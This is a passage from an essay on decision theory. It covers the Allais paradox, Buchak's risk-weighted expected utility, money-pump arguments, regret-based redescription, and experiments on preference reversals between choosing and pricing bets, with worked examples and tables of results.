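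Suppose an agent uses r(p) = p² and has real utilities of 0 for nothing, 1 for $1m and 2 for $5m:

| Gamble | Calculation | Risk-weighted value | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1B | 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 | 0.9901 | 1.09 |
| 2A | 0.11² × 1 | 0.0121 | 0.11 |
| 2B | 0.10² × 2 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

She makes the Allais choices, whereas someone with the same utilities who followed the expected utility rule would choose both B gambles.

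She gives a one-point drop in probability more weight in the first choice than in the second. Choosing 1B over 1A lowers her chance of winning at least $1m from 100 to 99 per cent, a loss of 1 − 0.9801 = 0.0199. Choosing 2B over 2A lowers it from 11 to 10 per cent, a loss of only 0.0121 − 0.01 = 0.0021. In both cases she gains 0.01 from the 10 per cent chance of getting $5m instead of $1m. This gain is smaller than the first loss but larger than the second, so she chooses 1A and 2B. Other utilities also produce the Allais choices with r(p) = p², as long as going from $1m to $5m is worth between 0.21 and 1.99 times as much to her as going from nothing to $1m.

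This agent violates Independence, unlike the earlier agent that averaged the square roots of its utilities. Her preferences are still transitive, because she ranks gambles by a single number assigned to each.

Her credences are also coherent. The rule resembles the one that Diecidue and Wakker derived by forbidding only comonotonic books, but their weights took the place of credences, whereas Buchak keeps the two separate. Her agent believes that ticket 1 has a 1 per cent chance of coming up whether it would bring her a fortune or nothing, so she is not a pessimist who thinks a result is more likely because it is bad.

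### Paying to swap out and back

Now suppose the agent holds 1B. An exploiter will draw a ticket and first reveal only whether it is one of tickets 1 to 11. He charges a fee worth 0.005 units of utility for each swap.

1. Before the draw, he offers her 1A in exchange for 1B. 1A is worth 1 − 0.005 = 0.995 to her after the fee, and 1B is worth 0.9901, so she pays.
2. If the ticket is one of the first eleven, she is sure of $1m. He then offers to replace it with what 1B would have given her at this point, a 10/11 chance of $5m. That is worth (10/11)² × 2 ≈ 1.65, so she pays again.

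| Ticket drawn | Utility if she had kept 1B | Utility after the swaps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.01 |
| 2–11 | 2 | 1.99 |
| 12–100 | 1 | 0.995 |

She is worse off in every case than if she had refused both offers. The second fee could be much larger, since she would pay up to 0.65 units for that swap.

Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an online introduction to expected utility, gives a simpler money pump for a related pattern. Suppose someone prefers a certain $1m to a 90 per cent chance of $5m, but prefers a 45 per cent chance of $5m to a 50 per cent chance of $1m. A coin is tossed, and she gets nothing if it lands heads. If it lands tails, she gets $1m with a switch set to A, or a 90 per cent chance of $5m with the switch set to B. Before the toss she pays a penny to move the switch from A to B, and if the coin lands tails she pays another penny to move it back.

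This second pump doesn't work on the agent who squares probabilities. Halving both chances of winning divides the values of both gambles by four, so it can't change which one she prefers. She is therefore a poor model of people in general, because experimenters have found this reversal even more often than the original one. But her choices show that an agent can pass one test of Independence and fail another.

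### Seeing the offers coming

The agent loses in the first pump only because she ignores the second offer when she accepts the first. A sophisticated chooser who holds 1B knows that she would swap back if the ticket turned out to be one of the first eleven, so swapping to 1A would mean paying to end up with 1B. She refuses and loses no money, but she doesn't get 1A, which she prefers.

Gustafsson describes a pump that works on her anyway. In our example, she starts with 1A. She knows that if the ticket is one of the first eleven, the exploiter will offer to swap her $1m for the 10/11 chance of $5m, without a fee. She also knows that she would accept, which would leave her with 1B. So when he offers in advance to cancel the swap for 0.005, she pays, because she values 1A minus the fee at 0.995 and 1B at only 0.9901. She ends up with 1A minus a fee, although she could have had 1A for free by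 refusing both offers.

The same preferences make her avoid free information. Suppose she must choose between 1A and 1B, and someone offers to tell her first whether the ticket is one of the first eleven. If it is, she will choose the chance of $5m. If it isn't, both gambles pay $1m. Choosing after she is told therefore amounts to taking 1B, worth 0.9901, while choosing now gives her 1A, worth 1, so she would pay not to be told. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists avoiding free information as a general worry about theories that reject Independence.

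These problems depend on the agent preferring a 10/11 chance of $5m to a certain $1m, and not everyone who makes the Allais choices has that preference. Gustafsson gives another argument that doesn't need it. Suppose a fair coin decides which gamble someone gets. One arrangement gives her 2A on heads and 1B on tails, and another gives her 2B on heads and 1A on tails. Both give her a 5 per cent chance of $5m, a 50 per cent chance of $1m and a 45 per cent chance of nothing, so before the toss she should be indifferent between them. But whichever way the coin lands, she will then prefer the gamble from the second arrangement.

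She starts with the first arrangement and knows that after the toss she will pay two small fees to swap. If the exploiter offers to cancel that swap for one fee, she accepts, since she pays less for the same odds of each prize. But she could have kept the first arrangement for nothing. This argument assumes that she prefers paying less when the odds of each prize are the same. Gustafsson points out that Buchak accepts this assumption.

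A resolute chooser who holds 1A decides to refuse both the cancellation and the later swap. She keeps 1A for free, which is the best result by her own rule. Resolute choice is more attractive here than it was for the agent with circular preferences, because that agent had no best plan. If she starts with 1B instead, she pays once to get 1A, which she prefers, and refuses to swap back. If ticket 1 comes up, she is better off than if she had kept 1B.

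But if she learns that the ticket is one of the first eleven, she has to keep a certain $1m even though the alternative is worth 1.65 under her rule. Gustafsson rejects this, as he did for circular preferences, because the 89 tickets that weren't drawn should no longer matter.

### Buchak's case for the rule

Buchak argues that decision theory is about taking the right means to one's ends. To do this, an agent must consider how good the ends are and how likely each act is to achieve them, and must also decide how far to risk something worse for the chance of something better. Two people who agree about all the utilities and probabilities in a choice might still disagree about whether a high minimum or a chance at a high maximum would better serve their aims. The function r measures an agent's judgement about this, which Buchak regards as neither a belief nor a desire. Under the expected utility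 rule, only one such judgement is correct, and she thinks the rule's defenders need to justify that.

In one of her examples, Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob gets as much out of a second $50 as out of the first, but he would rather have $50 for sure than risk having nothing. Both prefer a sure $50 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. If we assume that they follow the expected utility rule, we have to conclude that both value the first $50 more than the second, which is false of Bob on the literal reading.

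Explaining all caution this way also has a strange consequence. Matthew Rabin considered an expected utility maximiser who values each extra dollar less than the last and who, however rich she was, would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. He proved that she must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount, no matter how large. An agent who values every dollar equally and uses r(p) = p² also refuses the smaller bet, because −100 + 0.25 × 210 is negative, but she accepts the larger one if the possible gain is more than $3,000.

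Critics might say that such an agent evaluates outcomes inconsistently, because how much an extra $10 adds to a gamble depends on which outcome it is added to. Buchak replies that the agent values the money consistently but also cares about how the payoffs are spread across the whole gamble. Suppose a coin pays more on tails than on heads, and someone is just willing to give up $20 on tails to gain $10 on heads. If heads already paid more than tails, she might refuse the same trade, even if the extra $10 meant as much to her. Buchak compares this with thinking it fair to take money from the richest person to help the poorest, but not from the poorest to help the richest.

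This is a good reply to the charge that uneven weighting is just a confusion about value or probability. The money pump is harder to dismiss, because Buchak defends the rule as a way of achieving one's ends, and an agent achieves nothing by paying to cancel an offer she could refuse. Buchak could recommend resolute choice, but the agent would then sometimes have to turn down a gamble that she should accept under the rule if she considered it alone.

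### Counting regret as part of the outcome

Another defence accepts the expected utility rule and denies that the Allais choices violate it. If someone takes 1B and draws ticket 1, she ends up with nothing after turning down a certain million, which may be much worse than ordinary bad luck. The proof that no utility function fits the choices assumed that "nothing" had the same utility in every gamble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Richard Pettigrew among those who defend expected utility by describing outcomes more fully in this way. Pettigrew treats an attitude to risk as a desire, so he includes it in the utilities instead of a separate function r.

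Suppose an agent has the same utilities as before, except that "nothing, after turning down a certain $1m" has a utility of −10. 1B is now worth 0.89 + 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.99, so she prefers 1A, which is worth 1. Neither 2A nor 2B involves turning down a certain $1m, so they are still worth 0.11 and 0.20, and she prefers 2B. She therefore makes the Allais choices while maximising expected utility.

She also avoids the first pump. She pays to swap 1B for 1A. But if the ticket is one of the first eleven, the 10/11 chance of $5m is worth only (10 × 2 − 10)/11 ≈ 0.91 to her, so she keeps the $1m.

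She will, however, pay to avoid an offer she could refuse. Suppose she holds 2B and knows that if the ticket drawn is one of the first eleven, someone will offer her a certain $1m in exchange for her chance of $5m. She would accept, which reduces the value of her position from 0.20 to 0.11, so she would pay up to 0.09 to prevent the offer. If she pays, she ends up with less money in every case than if she had let the offer come and refused it. But she isn't worse off in every case by her own standards, because if ticket 1 comes up, she wins nothing but has no refusal to regret. Whether this is a money pump depends on whether we count regret as part of the outcome.

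Richard Bradley and Orri Stefánsson developed this idea into a general theory in which an agent can have desires about what would have happened as well as what does happen. She can then consider winning nothing worse if another choice would have guaranteed a prize. In other work they let her care about the chances themselves, so she can prefer a higher chance of a prize to a lower one even supposing she wins it.

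### When redescription excuses too much

Gustafsson's worry that redescription could excuse any choice applies here too. The agent who squares probabilities values 1B at only 0.9901, although its expected utility is 1.09. If we say that bearing 1B's risk lowers the utility of each of its outcomes by 0.0999, its expected utility becomes 0.9901. Making a similar adjustment for every gamble turns her into an expected utility maximiser without changing any of her preferences. This would work for any rule that gives each gamble a number, however foolish the rule. James Dreier raised the concern that redescription makes the constraints of decision theory trivial, and it is also one of Buchak's main objections.

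Another difficulty, which John Broome pointed out, is that the usual theorems require an agent to have preferences about every way of assigning outcomes to states, including impossible ones. For example, if one outcome is "nothing, after an unlucky gamble", she must have preferences about an option that is certain to produce it. No such option is possible, because an option that is certain to give her nothing involves no gamble.

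A 2017 blog post, *Localism in decision theory*, replies that redescription leaves the theory empty only if we look at behaviour alone. Given an agent's beliefs and desires, the expected utility rule still determines what she should choose, so someone who doesn't care about risk or regret makes a mistake if she takes both 1A and 2B. We can also restrict which desires count as rational without excluding every desire about risk or fairness. The post compares such desires with a basic desire to own either exactly 48,526 concert tickets or a number of dollars divisible by 217, which a theory based only on possessions would allow.

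Arbital accepts that people can value the feeling of certainty but doubts that it is usually worth so much. If the decision takes a minute, the feeling lasts a minute, while millions of dollars could make a difference for the rest of someone's life. This seems right as advice, but it doesn't show that someone who does value the feeling that much is inconsistent.

On the literal reading, there is a fact about what the agent values, which limits redescription in a way the constructed reading does not. If she really minds turning down a certain million and ending up with nothing, the utilities 0, 1 and 2 left out something she cared about, and her choices were consistent. But Bob may feel no regret and simply think that a guaranteed $50 serves his aims better, in which case adding regret to his utilities to save the rule would misdescribe him. The agent who squares probabilities can't use this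 defence either if her utilities already include everything she cares about. If she makes the choices anyway, her utility function doesn't stop her from paying to keep what she already had.

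## Preference reversals: choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

An agent who makes the Allais choices can still rank every gamble from best to worst. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic suspected that many people have no such ranking, even for simple bets. In 1968 they had found that probabilities mattered most when people chose between bets, while the amounts of money mattered most when people priced them. So they tried to construct pairs of bets for which people would choose one and put a higher price on the other. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, give this example:

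| | Chance of winning | Prize | Chance of losing | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-bet | 0.99 | $4 | 0.01 | $1 |
| $-bet | 0.33 | $16 | 0.67 | $2 |

The P-bet offers a high chance of a modest prize, and the $-bet offers a low chance of a large one. Their expected values are almost the same, at 0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 1 = $3.95 for the P-bet and 0.33 × 16 − 0.67 × 2 = $3.94 for the $-bet.

A sensible person could choose either bet, but she should put a higher price on the one she chooses. Lichtenstein and Slovic predicted that many people would choose the P-bet and price the $-bet higher, so this is called a predicted reversal. An unpredicted reversal is choosing the $-bet and pricing the P-bet higher.

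### Why choices and prices should agree

Suppose the price someone puts on a bet is the smallest sum for which she would sell it. She is then indifferent between the bet and its price. If she prefers the P-bet to the $-bet, we have

price of P-bet ~ P-bet ≻ $-bet ~ price of $-bet,

where ≻ means that she prefers what is on the left. By transitivity, she prefers the price of the P-bet to the price of the $-bet. Since she prefers more money to less, the price of the P-bet must be higher.

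Any rule that ranks gambles by a single number and counts more money as better, including expected utility, makes an agent put the higher price on the bet she chooses. Someone who maximises expected utility and values every dollar equally prices the P-bet at $3.95 and the $-bet at $3.94, and chooses the P-bet. The agent who squares probabilities is far more cautious. If she values every dollar equally, the P-bet is worth −1 + 0.99² × 5 ≈ $3.90 to her and the $-bet −2 + 0.33² × 18 ≈ −$0.04, so she would pay four cents to get rid of the $-bet. She too chooses the P-bet, which she prices higher. Regret theory can accommodate reversals only because it allows circular preferences.

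The argument doesn't quite work for buying prices, as Lichtenstein and Slovic point out in a footnote. Suppose each dollar an agent loses lowers her utility by one unit, and each of the first four dollars she gains raises it by one unit. Further gains add little, so that gaining $11 is worth 5.5 units and gaining $16 is worth 6. Offered a free choice between a certain $4 and an even chance of $16, she takes the $4, because 4 is more than 0.5 × 6 = 3. She would pay no more than $4 for a certain $4. But she would pay $5 for the even chance of $16, because 0.5 × 5.5 − 0.5 × 5 = 0.25, which is more than 0. She chooses one option and bids more for the other, yet she always follows the expected utility rule. This is possible because paying for a bet changes the sums she could end up with, whereas setting a selling price does not.

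### The experiments of 1971 and 1973

In their first experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic asked 173 male undergraduates to choose between imaginary bets. After about an hour of other work, the students saw the bets again one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. Of these students, 127 reversed every time they had chosen a P-bet. The students had also rated how strongly they preferred each bet they chose, and the ratings were as high when they reversed as when they were consistent. So the reversals don't seem to come from people who hardly cared which bet they got.

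The second experiment used buying prices and 49 new pairs of bets, again imaginary. Seventy-four students took part, and the results cover 66 of them. They made fewer predicted reversals than people in the first experiment, mainly because they priced the $-bets lower. Selling prices for $-bets in the first experiment averaged $3.56 above expected value, while buying prices in the second averaged 4 cents below it. Expected utility theory fits the difference in reversals badly, because it rules them out with selling prices, where they were more common, but can allow them with buying prices.

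In their third experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic tried to make careless answers unlikely. They tested 14 students individually, played the bets on a roulette wheel and paid out the winnings. Each student went through the choices three times. On the last round the experimenter reminded him of his earlier choices, and only his final answers counted. The student then priced every bet three times in the same way.

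To encourage honest prices, they used a procedure that Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak had published in 1964. The student states the lowest price he would accept for a bet, and the experimenter draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as the stated price, the student sells the bet for the amount offered. Otherwise he plays it. Suppose a bet is worth $3 to him. If he asks for $5 and the offer is $4, he has to play a bet he would rather have sold. If he asks for $2 and the offer is $2.50, he has to sell a bet he would rather have played. Someone who follows the expected utility rule therefore does best by naming the bet's true value to him.

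| | Predicted reversals, as a share of all responses | Unpredicted reversals, as a share of all responses | Predicted reversals, as a share of P-bet choices | Unpredicted reversals, as a share of $-bet choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling prices, imaginary bets | 42.5% | 3.1% | 83% | 6% |
| Buying prices, imaginary bets | 27.1% | 12.7% | 51% | 27% |
| Selling prices, real bets | 32.1% | 4.8% | 56% | 11% |

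The last two columns can mislead. Suppose 100 people all truly prefer the $-bet, but each has a 10 per cent chance of slipping when choosing and a separate 10 per cent chance when pricing. We would expect ten of them to choose the P-bet by mistake, and nine of those ten to price the $-bet higher, which is a predicted reversal rate of 90 per cent. Of the 90 who choose the $-bet, nine would price the P-bet higher, an unpredicted reversal rate of 10 per cent. The rates differ even though slips alone would produce nine reversals of each kind. Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, a review of the research, argues that inconsistency alone doesn't challenge the theory of rational choice, since people may decide with some randomness. The challenge comes from the imbalance between the two kinds of reversal.

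Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether slips could produce the imbalance they found. In their model, a person has the same preference in both tasks but sometimes reports the opposite, perhaps more often in one task than in the other. Let p be the probability that someone truly prefers the P-bet. To fit the three experiments, p(1 − p) would have to be 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270, but it can never exceed 0.25.

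If someone really does choose one bet and ask a higher price for the other, no utility function fits both answers, as with the Allais choices. On the literal reading, she may still value $4 and $16 to definite degrees, but she can't be applying the same rule to those values when she chooses and when she sets prices. Her utilities are also hard to discover, because two reasonable ways of asking about her preferences between gambles give opposite answers. Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that researchers should be suspicious of utilities inferred from either choices or bids.

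Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the experiment in a Las Vegas casino, with patrons who gambled their own money, because students in a laboratory might not take bets seriously. They report in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* that these gamblers also used different strategies for choosing and for pricing, and reversed their preferences both on bets with a positive expected value and on bets with a negative one.

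### An attempt to discredit the finding

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott thought the results, taken at face value, were worse for economics than ordinary violations of transitivity, because they suggested that people might not be optimising anything, even in the simplest choices. In their 1979 paper, *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, they set out to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics.

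They listed 13 possible explanations of the reversals. Most people in the earlier experiments had played for imaginary money, and those who played for real money had won points without knowing what a point was worth until the end. Other explanations were that people who win money as they go along may become more willing to take risks, that sellers are used to asking for more than they would accept, and that the experimenters were psychologists, who have a reputation for deceiving their subjects.

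Grether and Plott reused pairs of bets from 1971. They paid one group a fixed $7, while the other group played or sold bets for real dollars. They drew one decision at random at the end to count, so that nobody's wealth changed during the session. When people chose the P-bet, they priced the $-bet higher 56 per cent of the time in the fixed-payment group and 70 per cent of the time in the group that played for money. Unpredicted reversals were again rare in both groups.

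In a second experiment, Grether and Plott avoided the language of selling and asked for "the exact dollar amount such that you are indifferent" between the bet and the money. Reversals were about as common as with selling prices, so bargaining habits don't explain them. They concluded that the inconsistency with preference theory remained.

Other economists were not convinced. Braga describes two further attempts, both from 1982. Werner Pommerehne, Friedrich Schneider and Peter Zweifel thought the prizes had been too small, so they multiplied them by 100, using play money that they converted into shares of a real pot of 2,000 Swiss francs divided among 84 people. Forty-five per cent of P-bet choices led to reversals, compared with 67 per cent for the same pairs in Grether and Plott's study. When people repeated the whole experiment, the rate fell only slightly, and the fall was not statistically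 significant.

Robert Reilly had noticed in conversation that several of his subjects didn't believe the money was real. He put $4 on each person's desk at the start and said he would add their winnings to it and subtract their losses. This seems to have reduced reversals, though he changed other things at the same time. Telling people the expected values of the bets also reduced reversals, but they stayed common.

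A later reanalysis by Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz, *Preference Reversals*, is more favourable to the economists. They agree that incentives barely changed the overall rate of reversals, but argue that this rate is the wrong measure. When people had a financial reason to state their true prices, the group's choices and prices matched more closely, and a model of stable preferences with errors fitted the data as well as any model could. The example of the 100 people shows how this is possible. If nearly everyone who plays for real money prefers the $-bet, the few who choose the P-bet will include many who chose it by mistake, and most of those will price the $-bet higher. Grether and Plott's 70 per cent is therefore weaker support than it seems for the claim that money made people less consistent.

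The evidence is mixed on whether people who reverse are close to indifferent between the bets. The strength ratings from 1971 suggest that they are not. But Alós–Ferrer, Granić and colleagues (2015) found in *Preference Reversals* that people took significantly longer over choices that led to reversals, as they might if those choices were harder.

### Taking money from someone who reverses

Suppose someone prices the $-bet at $9 and the P-bet at $4, but would rather play the P-bet. An exploiter who owns both bets can offer her three trades:

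| | Her money | What she holds |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | Nothing |
| She buys the $-bet for $9 | −9 | $-bet |
| She swaps it for the P-bet, which she prefers | −9 | P-bet |
| She sells the P-bet for $4 | −5 | Nothing |

She has lost $5 without playing either bet, and if she keeps to her prices and her choice, the exploiter can start again.

The first trade assumes that she would buy the $-bet at her selling price. But many people ask for more to part with a bet than they would pay to get it, and the gap is especially wide for $-bets. If she would sell the $-bet for no less than $9 but pay no more than $5 for it, the exploiter can take at most $1.

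Not every reversal in buying prices makes someone exploitable. The agent who would pay $5 for an even chance of $16, but would choose a certain $4 over it, can't be pumped this way. Once she has paid the $5, swapping the bet for $4 would leave her a dollar down, with a utility of −1, while keeping the bet has an expected utility of 0.25. She refuses to swap because she preferred the certain $4 only when both options were free.

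Lichtenstein and Slovic tried these trades in interviews with 11 of the 14 students from their third experiment. They first pointed out the inconsistency, and six students changed at least one answer after a little persuasion. Three more changed only after the experimenters took them through the money pump. The other two refused to change anything and insisted that their answers reflected how they really felt.

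Lichtenstein's transcript of one interview shows a student following the argument and still resisting it. He had a choice between a 35/36 chance of winning 400 points (losing 100 otherwise) and an 11/36 chance of winning 1,600 (losing 150 otherwise). He had chosen the safer bet all three times, but his final prices were 400 points for the safer bet and 550 for the riskier one. Lichtenstein sold him the riskier bet for 550 and swapped it for the safer one. He remarked, "I'm losing money." She then bought the safer bet for 401 points, one point more than his price, which left him 149 points down.

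He laughed and agreed that his answers were inconsistent, but he couldn't find one he was willing to change. He said he could not raise the 400 because the bet never paid more than that. (In fact, 400 was already too much, since the bet could also lose him 100.) He could lower the 550 to 399, "just to make myself look rational", but he wouldn't have sold the bet for that. He still preferred to play the safer bet because he was almost sure to win.

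It isn't obvious that such people ought to change how they decide. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people price bets by rough methods because exact ones take effort, and that the rough methods may do nearly as well in a world that isn't designed to exploit them. This is a fair defence of the methods as habits, but it doesn't cover the student who has just watched himself lose 149 points and still endorses all three answers.

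### Does losing money cure it?

*Preference reversal and arbitrage* (1985), by Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien, was an early study of this kind. Arbitrage means profiting from a difference in prices, as the exploiter does here. Braga notes that they focused on the total number of inconsistencies, which makes it hard to separate the predicted pattern from random errors.

The clearest results come from Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*. Whenever people's choices and prices were inconsistent, the experimenters put them through a cycle of losing trades and then gave them the same tasks again. People soon learned to give answers that nobody could exploit, and they also did so with new pairs of bets.

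Todd Cherry, Thomas Crocker and Jason Shogren found in 2003 that the lesson carried over to imaginary gambles for experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear, where no one could take any money. People became more consistent mainly by lowering their prices for $-bets rather than by changing their choices. In 2007 Cherry and Shogren got similar effects by explaining money pumps with hypothetical examples. People in that study also lowered their prices for long shots outside these pairs.

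Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, review these experiments and doubt that they reveal much about ordinary life. In these experiments, someone who loses money within minutes of giving an inconsistent answer can easily see why. Outside a laboratory, transparent money pumps are mostly confidence tricks, and people probably protect themselves with simple rules, such as ignoring offers from strangers at the door, rather than by making their preferences consistent.

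### Reversals in repeated markets

A market gives people a different kind of feedback by showing them what price a bet fetches and whether they sold it, without anyone setting out to exploit their inconsistencies. Cox and Grether (1996), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, had people price bets in a second-price auction. In the selling version, everyone names the lowest price they would accept, and whoever names the lowest price sells at the second-lowest. A seller's own price therefore affects whether she sells but not how much she receives, so she has no reason to exaggerate.

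In the first round of the auction, people made the usual reversals, whether or not they were playing for money. After five repetitions, their prices generally agreed with their choices, and predicted reversals were no longer more common than unpredicted ones. Cox and Grether also had people price bets individually, using the random-offer procedure from 1971. The results were similar to the auction's in the first round but differed by the fifth, so repetition alone doesn't explain the improvement. Tasks in which people revealed their values by choosing produced fewer reversals than pricing tasks, both in markets and for people deciding alone.

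Loomes and colleagues suspected that the auction itself might explain part of this result. People who are unsure what a bet is worth to them may move their next price towards the last market price, even though it contains no information about that value. In a second-price selling auction, the market price is close to the lowest asking price, so asking prices would drift down. They would drift further for $-bets, because a bet that could pay a large prize has a wider range of plausible prices. Reversals would then become rarer even if nobody had discovered a consistent preference. In Cox and Grether's data, people asked for less after seeing lower prices.

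To reduce this bias, Loomes and colleagues set the market price at the median, the middle price in each group of five or seven traders. They recruited 175 students. The $-bet was a 19 per cent chance of £18, worth £3.42 on average, and the P-bet was an 81 per cent chance of £4, worth £3.24. The students bought and sold each bet in auctions of six rounds, and chose between the two bets once, at the end. A computer found each student's highest or lowest price through a series of simpler questions, such as whether she would accept £6, rather than asking for the price directly.

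| | First round | Sixth round |
|---|---|---|
| Selling: chose the P-bet, priced the $-bet higher | 49 | 42 |
| Selling: chose the $-bet, priced the P-bet higher | 10 | 19 |
| Buying: chose the P-bet, priced the $-bet higher | 39 | 41 |
| Buying: chose the $-bet, priced the P-bet higher | 10 | 12 |

With selling prices, the imbalance shrank but remained highly significant, and the total number of reversals rose from 59 to 61. The results with buying prices barely changed.

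The market did remove most of a different anomaly, the gap between selling and buying prices for the $-bet. The average selling price fell from £5.39 to £4.14, while the average buying price fell only from £3.93 to £3.61. Both prices were still above the bet's average payout of £3.42. Most people are cautious when they choose between bets, and a cautious person would rather have a certain £3.50 than this bet. Loomes and colleagues regard it as a reversal in its own right when such a person asks £4.14 for the bet.

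They also looked for reversals among the traders whose mistakes the market should be most likely to correct. A trader loses money by naming a wrong price only if it changes whether she trades. Suppose a bet is worth £4 to a seller who asks £9 for it. If the market price is £5, she misses a profit of £1 and has a reason to ask for less next time. If the market price is £3, she was right not to sell, so she has no reason to change her price. Traders whose prices are close to the market price should therefore be the most consistent. By the sixth round, 58 students were asking within 50 pence of the market price for both bets. Seventeen of them made the predicted reversal and five made the opposite one, which is about the same rate as among the other students.

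## What causes preference reversals

Someone who chooses the P-bet but prices the $-bet higher seems to have no single ranking of the two, if we assume that her preferences are transitive, that the prices she states are her true ones, and that she applies the same definite preferences in both tasks without error. Each rival explanation drops at least one of these assumptions, and some are more compatible than others with her answers coming from a real utility function.

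### Honest prices from circular preferences

Suppose someone prefers the $-bet to a certain $3.80, a certain $3.80 to the P-bet, and the P-bet to the $-bet. Her true price for the $-bet is then above $3.80, and her true price for the P-bet is below it. If she reports both prices honestly, she makes the usual reversal without any error.

Regret theory allows preference reversals. Under this theory, an agent can have a literal utility function that assigns a definite utility to each sum of money, and still lack a consistent ranking of gambles.

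Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, point out that regret theory cannot explain strong reversals, in which someone chooses the P-bet but prices the $-bet above the P-bet's top prize. If the P-bet pays at most $4 and she prices the $-bet at $6, she would have to prefer the $-bet to a certain $5, which is more than the P-bet could ever pay, yet she chose the P-bet over the $-bet.

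### A price that depends on Independence

Most experimenters obtain prices with the procedure of Becker, DeGroot and Marschak, in which the person sells the bet if a random offer is at least as high as her stated price, and plays it otherwise. An expected utility maximiser does best by stating her true price, because she can consider each possible offer separately.

Considering the offers separately relies on Independence. Edi Karni and Zvi Safra showed in 1987 that someone who violates Independence may do better by naming a different price, even if her preferences are transitive.

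Take the agent who squares probabilities and values every dollar equally. She is pricing an even chance of $100, and the offer is equally likely to be anything from zero to $100. Let s be her stated price, in units of $100. With probability s the offer is too low and she plays the bet. Otherwise she receives an offer between s and 1. Her chance of ending up with more than t is therefore 1 − s/2 if t is below s, and 1 − t + s/2 if t is above it. Her rule squares these chances and adds them up over every t from 0 to 1:

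V(s) = s(1 − s/2)² + ∫ₛ¹ (1 − t + s/2)² dt.

This is greatest when s² − 3s + 1 = 0, which gives s ≈ 0.382. So she should ask for $38.20, even though in a direct choice she would take any certain sum above $25 over the bet. Turning down a certain $30 for the bet would mean giving up certainty, which matters a great deal to her. Nothing is certain before the experimenter draws the offer, so she gives up less by asking for a higher price.

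The same calculation for a 0.9 chance of $35, with the same range of offers, produces a reversal:

| | What the bet is worth to her | Price she should state |
|---|---|---|
| P-bet: 0.9 chance of $35 | $28.35 | $31.44 |
| $-bet: 0.5 chance of $100 | $25.00 | $38.20 |

Charles Holt had made a related point in 1986 about experiments that pick one of a subject's decisions at random to determine the payoff. A subject who violates Independence may choose differently when a choice is part of this larger lottery than when it is the only choice.

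On this explanation, reversals are not evidence against a literal utility function. The agent in the table has one, since she ranks every gamble by a single number. But she doesn't follow the expected utility rule, and the procedure gives true prices only for people who do.

But the explanation only works if ordinary subjects treat the whole procedure as one gamble with several stages, which is a lot to expect of them. Reversals also occur without the random offer. *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals* (Collins and James, 2015) describes a 1989 experiment by Cox and Epstein in which people still made reversals when they played whichever bet they had priced higher and sold the other for a flat fee.

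### Adding a sure sum to the comparison

Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman designed an experiment in 1990 to separate the possible causes. People priced both bets, chose between them, and chose between each bet and a sure sum set in advance.

Suppose someone chooses the P-bet but prices it at $3 and the $-bet at $6, and the sure sum is $4. Her prices imply that she prefers the $-bet to the $4 and the $4 to the P-bet. If her choices agree, her preferences are circular. If they don't, at least one of her prices doesn't match her choices. Tversky and his colleagues sorted the reversals in which the sure sum fell between the two prices:

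| Choices involving the sure sum | Diagnosis | Share of reversals |
|---|---|---|
| $-bet over the sum, and the sum over the P-bet | Circular preferences | 10% |
| The sum over both bets | $-bet priced too high | 66% |
| Both bets over the sum | P-bet priced too low | 6% |
| P-bet over the sum, and the sum over the $-bet | Both prices wrong | 18% |

So people had overpriced the $-bet in about 84 per cent of these reversals.

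The experimenters avoided Karni and Safra's problem by using each person's prices only to rank the bets. At the end they drew a pair of bets, and each person played either the one she had chosen or the one she had priced higher, with equal probability. The agent who squares probabilities would have no reason to reverse under this scheme, because she never prefers a coin toss between two bets to the better of the two. Tversky and his colleagues also found reversals between delayed payments, which involved no gambles.

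One explanation for preference reversals is that choosing and pricing draw on different mental processes. People give more weight to whatever is measured in the same units as their answer, so the size of the prize matters more when they price a bet in dollars than when they choose between bets. Psychologists call this scale compatibility. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested in 1971 that people price a bet by starting from the prize and adjusting downwards, but not far enough. If so, people may not have a single ranking of the bets that underlies both their choices and their prices.

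Loomes and Pogrebna have two reservations about the diagnosis. First, only the order of the prices affected what people won, so nobody had a reason to get their size right, and it is risky to call a price too high. Second, the few preset sums might all fall outside the range in which a person's preferences are circular. The second reservation seems weaker, because if someone's prices are accurate, every sum between them will reveal the cycle. The test could therefore miss it only in people who also misprice.

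The 10 per cent may even be too high, because random choices can look circular. Loomes and Pogrebna imagine 100 people who are, on average, indifferent between the two bets and between each bet and the same sure sum. When the sure sum rises slightly, people still choose the $-bet over it 27 per cent of the time but the P-bet only 7 per cent, because choices involving the $-bet are more erratic. About 0.5 × 0.27 × 0.93, or 12 to 13 per cent, will then choose the P-bet over the $-bet, the $-bet over the sure sum, and the sure sum over the P-bet, which is the cycle that matches the usual reversal. Only 2 or 3 per cent will make the opposite cycle.

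### Errors that lean one way

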